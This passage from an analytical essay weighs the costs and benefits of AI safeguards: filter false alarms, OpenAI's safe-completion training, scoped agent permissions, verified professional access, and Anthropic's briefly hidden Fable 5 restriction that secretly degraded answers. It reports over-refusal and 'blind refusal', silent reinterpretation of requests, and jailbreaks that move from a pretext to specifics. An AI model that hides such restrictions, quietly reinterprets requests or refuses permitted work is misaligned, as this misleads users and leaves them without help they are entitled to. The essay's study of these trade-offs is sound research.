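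A more accurate filter can reduce false alarms without giving up as much protection. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes rewriting the filter's rules with expert advice and retraining it. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related interventions by about 85%. The same percentage cut to the 999 false alarms above would leave about 150, still more than the 95 harmful requests the filter catches.

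Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in the next version. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the model search for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them. This helps defenders, but attackers can also use a list of flaws.

It isn't clear how many users stay because of such improvements. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. But his company benefits when customers use several models, and the users may have had other reasons for wanting to depend less on Claude.

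### Safer answers in place of refusals

OpenAI has tried to replace many flat refusals with "safe completions", in which the model helps as far as it safely can. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that older training taught models to judge a user's intent and then either comply or refuse. The same dangerous question could therefore get a full answer or a refusal, depending on how innocently it was phrased.

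The new training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. In the second, automated graders give each reply a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. The model's reward is

r = h × s.

Suppose a reply's reward in training is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. A detailed answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.2 for safety gets a reward of 0.18. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.1. General guidance that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6, so training favours it over the other two. A seriously unsafe reply scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is.

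To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the two models' replies to 2,000 real prompts on illicit behaviour, some of them harmless. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%; the rest were ties.

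Unsafe replies also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe replies from GPT-5, which was trained with safe completion, could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole drop. In the controlled comparison on the same subject, safe completion made replies more helpful but left their safety about the same.

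The new training did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. The drop is unsurprising, because a model trained to offer something useful will sometimes give too much help.

OpenAI's graders judged replies, not what people did after reading them. Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred partial compliance to refusals, so safe completions might reduce circumvention. But a determined user can also build on general guidance. Yuan and colleagues themselves describe jailbreaks that begin with a respectable pretext and then push the model from general discussion into specifics. A test of whether safe completions reduce circumvention would have to follow whole conversations, including any the user starts afterwards with another chatbot.

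Safe completions can also mislead users, because a vague reply can look complete. Li and colleagues point out that a model can even silently reinterpret a request as a harmless one and answer that instead. OpenAI's graders reward transparent refusals, and in the published GPT-5 example the model openly declines to give details before offering general help. But the reward formula doesn't require a general answer to mention what it leaves out.

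*ALTSTEER* (2026) instead keeps the refusal explicit and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. A chatbot could do much the same with one sentence, such as "I've left out the doses; a pharmacist can tell you." This makes the safeguard easier to notice, so more people may try to get round it. For medical and legal questions, that risk is probably worth taking, because the user is the person most likely to be harmed by an omission they don't know about.

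### Fewer and better questions

An AI agent could interrupt people less if they set rules in advance, but in Yan's experiment, people who did this blocked fewer unwanted actions than people who decided on each action separately. Allowing for the margin of error, the gap was between 8 and 32 percentage points.

The rules worked when they left the participant nothing to decide. "Never" rules blocked 31 unwanted actions without interrupting anyone. But of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because an "ask" rule referred them to the participant, who approved them. Writing rules also didn't reliably save time over the simulated day. Yan recruited extra people for this group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

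For another 44 participants, a model screened the assistant's 18 actions. It let eight through and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. Most of the prompts these participants saw therefore concerned unwanted actions, but they blocked only 54% of those actions, compared with 60% among people who had to approve everything. Removing routine prompts spared people interruptions but didn't make them stricter. It might help more in a coding session with hundreds of prompts, where fatigue has more time to build up.

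Rules in plain language also need software that can tell which actions they cover. Yan tested a classifier by simulating a ban on each kind of action. The classifier missed 14% of the tools that the ban should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from false alarms to 7%.

In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) propose limiting the scope of each approval. In many agents, a user who clicks "always allow" for an email tool approves every future email, whatever its content or recipient. Their system, ConLeash, describes each action by what it reads, where the result goes, how sensitive the data are and what the action changes. A later action goes ahead without a prompt only if it stays within an earlier approval on all four counts. For example, an agent with permission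 to read a user's tax folder could open another file there, but would have to ask before reading her photos or deleting anything. Users can also set prohibitions that no later approval overrides.

On a test set that the researchers built from 984 recorded sequences of actions, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless actions through without asking and caught 99.4% of actions that went beyond what the user had approved. It did slightly worse on 50 real agent sessions, catching 278 of 291 such actions. If each catch led to a prompt, users would see an average of between five and six prompts in a session of about 29 actions.

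Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. They gave lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when they could limit the scope, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash. This is encouraging because limited permissions let people avoid repeated prompts without approving everything. But the study was small, and preferring ConLeash doesn't show that people choose sensible limits. ConLeash may also still have to ask the user when it catches a dangerous action, and Anthropic's paid testers stopped only about one in seven dangerous actions.

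Permissions can also widen over time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns that each "always allow" adds to what an agent may do, and that nothing later takes permissions away. Limited approvals could add up in the same way, but more slowly. Developers could make them expire at the end of a task, although users would then have to answer some of the same questions again.

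### Verified access for professionals

Security researchers and biologists often need what a filter should withhold from strangers. A developer can check who they are and give them a version with fewer restrictions. This would remove one reason for professionals to switch to open models, as Hugging Face's security team did, and let the developer keep a stricter filter for everyone else.

Verification can be slow. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it said some biomedical researchers would get access to its biology capabilities in the coming weeks. Two months later, the company acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its programme for life scientists but hadn't opened it to others. By then, a researcher with a deadline could easily have moved to another model.

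Monitoring for misuse also reduces users' privacy. Anthropic required business customers to let it keep all their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. After customers objected, it let eligible ones use Fable 5.1 without having their data retained, and planned a system that would keep the data in the customer's own cloud storage. Large companies can negotiate such arrangements more easily than freelance security testers.

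Any test of who deserves access will exclude some legitimate users. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. Students, hobbyists and people without an employer to vouch for them may also struggle to qualify. Three days after Fable 5's release, the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using it. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone until 1 July.

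Verification doesn't establish what people intend, either. A qualified biologist can misuse a model, and a thief can steal a verified account or buy access to one. Verified access is therefore most useful when the developer can also limit which safeguards are relaxed for each professional. Anthropic's life sciences programme, for example, relaxes only the biology filters.

### Visible or hidden safeguards

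Fable 5 also came with a hidden safeguard. According to the original system card, as quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, using methods including altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. The restriction would "not be visible to the user", who would get a worse answer.

Many AI researchers were furious. One of them, Nathan Lambert, called the plan "appalling", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. According to Fortune (2026), critics felt that a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them it won't. The Next Web (2026) notes that the restriction was meant to keep out Chinese AI labs, but the loudest complaints came from Anthropic's own side.

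The company reversed course within days. According to the 11 June changelog of its system card, flagged requests now go to a weaker model, as they do for biology and cybersecurity, and the user gets a notice. In the revised document, the company also acknowledges that the first version changed the model's capabilities while it was running.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to learn what triggers it. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false alarms. Anthropic apologised for hiding the safeguard and called it "the wrong tradeoff".

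The original reasoning for hiding safeguards is partly right. People who don't notice a safeguard won't resent it or try to get round it, and an attacker who gets a subtly wrong answer may not realise they need to try another jailbreak.

A hidden filter also leaves innocent users unaware that they have triggered it. Someone whose harmless request triggers a visible filter can rephrase it, complain or use another product. If the filter is hidden, they may spend days building on a bad answer, and the developer won't hear about the mistake. The rate of reported false alarms could therefore be low only because nobody noticed them.

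Hidden safeguards also make it harder to judge the model's other answers. Because Anthropic published the policy but hid when it applied, many people had reason to be suspicious. An engineer who got a poor answer about training software, for example, couldn't tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened it on purpose. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all requests, the restriction could have affected up to 30% of their requests.

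Designers can tell users that a safeguard has acted without revealing exactly what triggered it. Anthropic now gives developers who build on its models a broad category of reason for a refusal. This seems the best default because, although it helps attackers a little, it lets everyone else correct mistakes.

### When is the annoyance worth it?

Let E be the harm that people would be expected to do each year without a safeguard, and q the share it prevents once some of them have got round it or gone elsewhere. If it causes N false alarms, each of which costs the user k, the safeguard is worthwhile when

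qE > Nk.

Suppose a safeguard raises ten million false alarms a year, each costing $1. If it targets petty misuse that does $5 million of harm a year, it isn't worth having even if it prevents all of that harm. But if it targets a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would do $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, and preventing just over 1% of that is enough to justify the safeguard. A safeguard against catastrophe can therefore be worthwhile even if most would-be attackers get round it.

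Anthropic used a similar argument for Fable 5. It launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. It said the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months.

The argument depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. If some false alarms delay medical research, raising the average cost of a false alarm from $1 to $100, the safeguard in the example would have to prevent the entire $1 billion of expected harm to break even. No one can measure the chance of a catastrophe precisely, so a company could justify almost any restriction by assuming that the chance is slightly higher.

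The benefit also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Anthropic's assessments suggested that Fable 5 could give a bioweapons developer help they couldn't find anywhere else, so having to use another model should hinder such a person a lot. But when the company investigated the Amazon researchers' technique, it found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. Blocking those requests on Fable 5 alone would have done little to stop an attacker. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but anyone with access to the other models could check it.

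Developers should review strict safeguards as other models improve. Anthropic and its partners have proposed rating jailbreaks partly by how much they let people do beyond what existing tools allow, and the same test would suit safeguards.

### The case for user autonomy

Some people object to these calculations because they leave out the user's right to decide. An adult who wants blunt information about a dangerous sport or a risky drug may knowingly accept the risk. A company that withholds the information treats the user as incompetent and may push them towards a worse source. This argument is strongest when only the user bears the risk, and much weaker when a mistake could start an epidemic.

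Rules can also be wrong. Li and colleagues cite research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people evade rules whether those rules are just, unjust or absurd. Someone trying to get round a censor or a discriminatory regulation may have a better moral case than the people who wrote the rule, but a model that can't distinguish just rules from unjust ones helps the rule-makers either way.

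Who decides on the safeguards also matters. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to impose visible filters on biology and cybersecurity, however frustrating they were, but thought the hidden restriction was damaging. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop its restriction on AI development altogether, even in its visible form. Anthropic says it fears speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, but those developers are also its competitors.

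These objections support letting users override safeguards that protect only themselves, after a clear warning. Congress abolished the seat belt interlock partly because drivers had no acceptable way to decline it. Similarly, people using an AI agent should be able to turn off confirmation prompts for files they own and can restore, but they have a much weaker claim to turn off prompts that protect their employer's customer database.

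### A trial of the net effect

To find out whether a safeguard reduces harm once users have reacted to it, researchers would need a randomised trial that follows people across more than one product. They could do this safely with simulated work, and Yan's simulated day is a good model. But the trial should last several weeks, because users may need time to adapt, just as drivers needed practice to learn how far they could rely on anti-lock brakes.

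Participants would manage a fictional company's email, files and budget with an AI assistant, and earn a bonus for finishing tasks. Made-up door codes could stand in for dangerous information, and some of the assistant's proposed actions would damage the simulated files. The researchers would randomly assign people to an assistant with no safeguard, one with flat refusals and constant prompts, or one that says when its answers are partial and asks for approvals with limited scope. Everyone could also open a second, less capable assistant with no safeguards.

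The researchers would record four kinds of behaviour and outcome.

| What to follow | How to measure it |
| --- | --- |
| Circumvention | Attempts to trick the assistant or switch its safeguards off, and how often they succeed |
| Switching | Tasks that people take to the second assistant, especially after a refusal |
| Checking | How many planted errors people catch on subjects that the safeguard doesn't cover |
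| Harm | Total losses from leaked codes, damaged files and uncaught errors, whichever assistant people used |

Some of the losses should come out of another participant's bonus, because many real safeguards protect other people. The analysis should compare all participants by the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they switched the safeguard off, to avoid repeating the mistake of the Bordeaux helmet trial.

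Suppose people without a safeguard lose an average of 100 points. The researchers could replay those people's sessions with the safeguard on to estimate the harm if nobody changed their behaviour. If the average loss in the replay is 50 points but people with the safeguard lose 70, their reactions have offset 40% of the expected benefit. Using the logs, the researchers might trace 12 of the 20 extra points to the second assistant, five to circumvention and three to less checking. This breakdown would be less certain than the total, because people would have chosen for themselves how to react.

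Such a trial would need far more people than Yan's. If 20% of participants caused a serious loss without a safeguard, researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 15%. They would also have to tell participants in advance that the assistant might withhold information or make mistakes, and this warning could make participants more careful than usual.

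Developers would learn little from the trial about people who intend serious harm, because few of them would volunteer and door codes in a fictional company wouldn't interest them. To guard against those people, developers would still have to rely on expert testers and evidence from real attacks.
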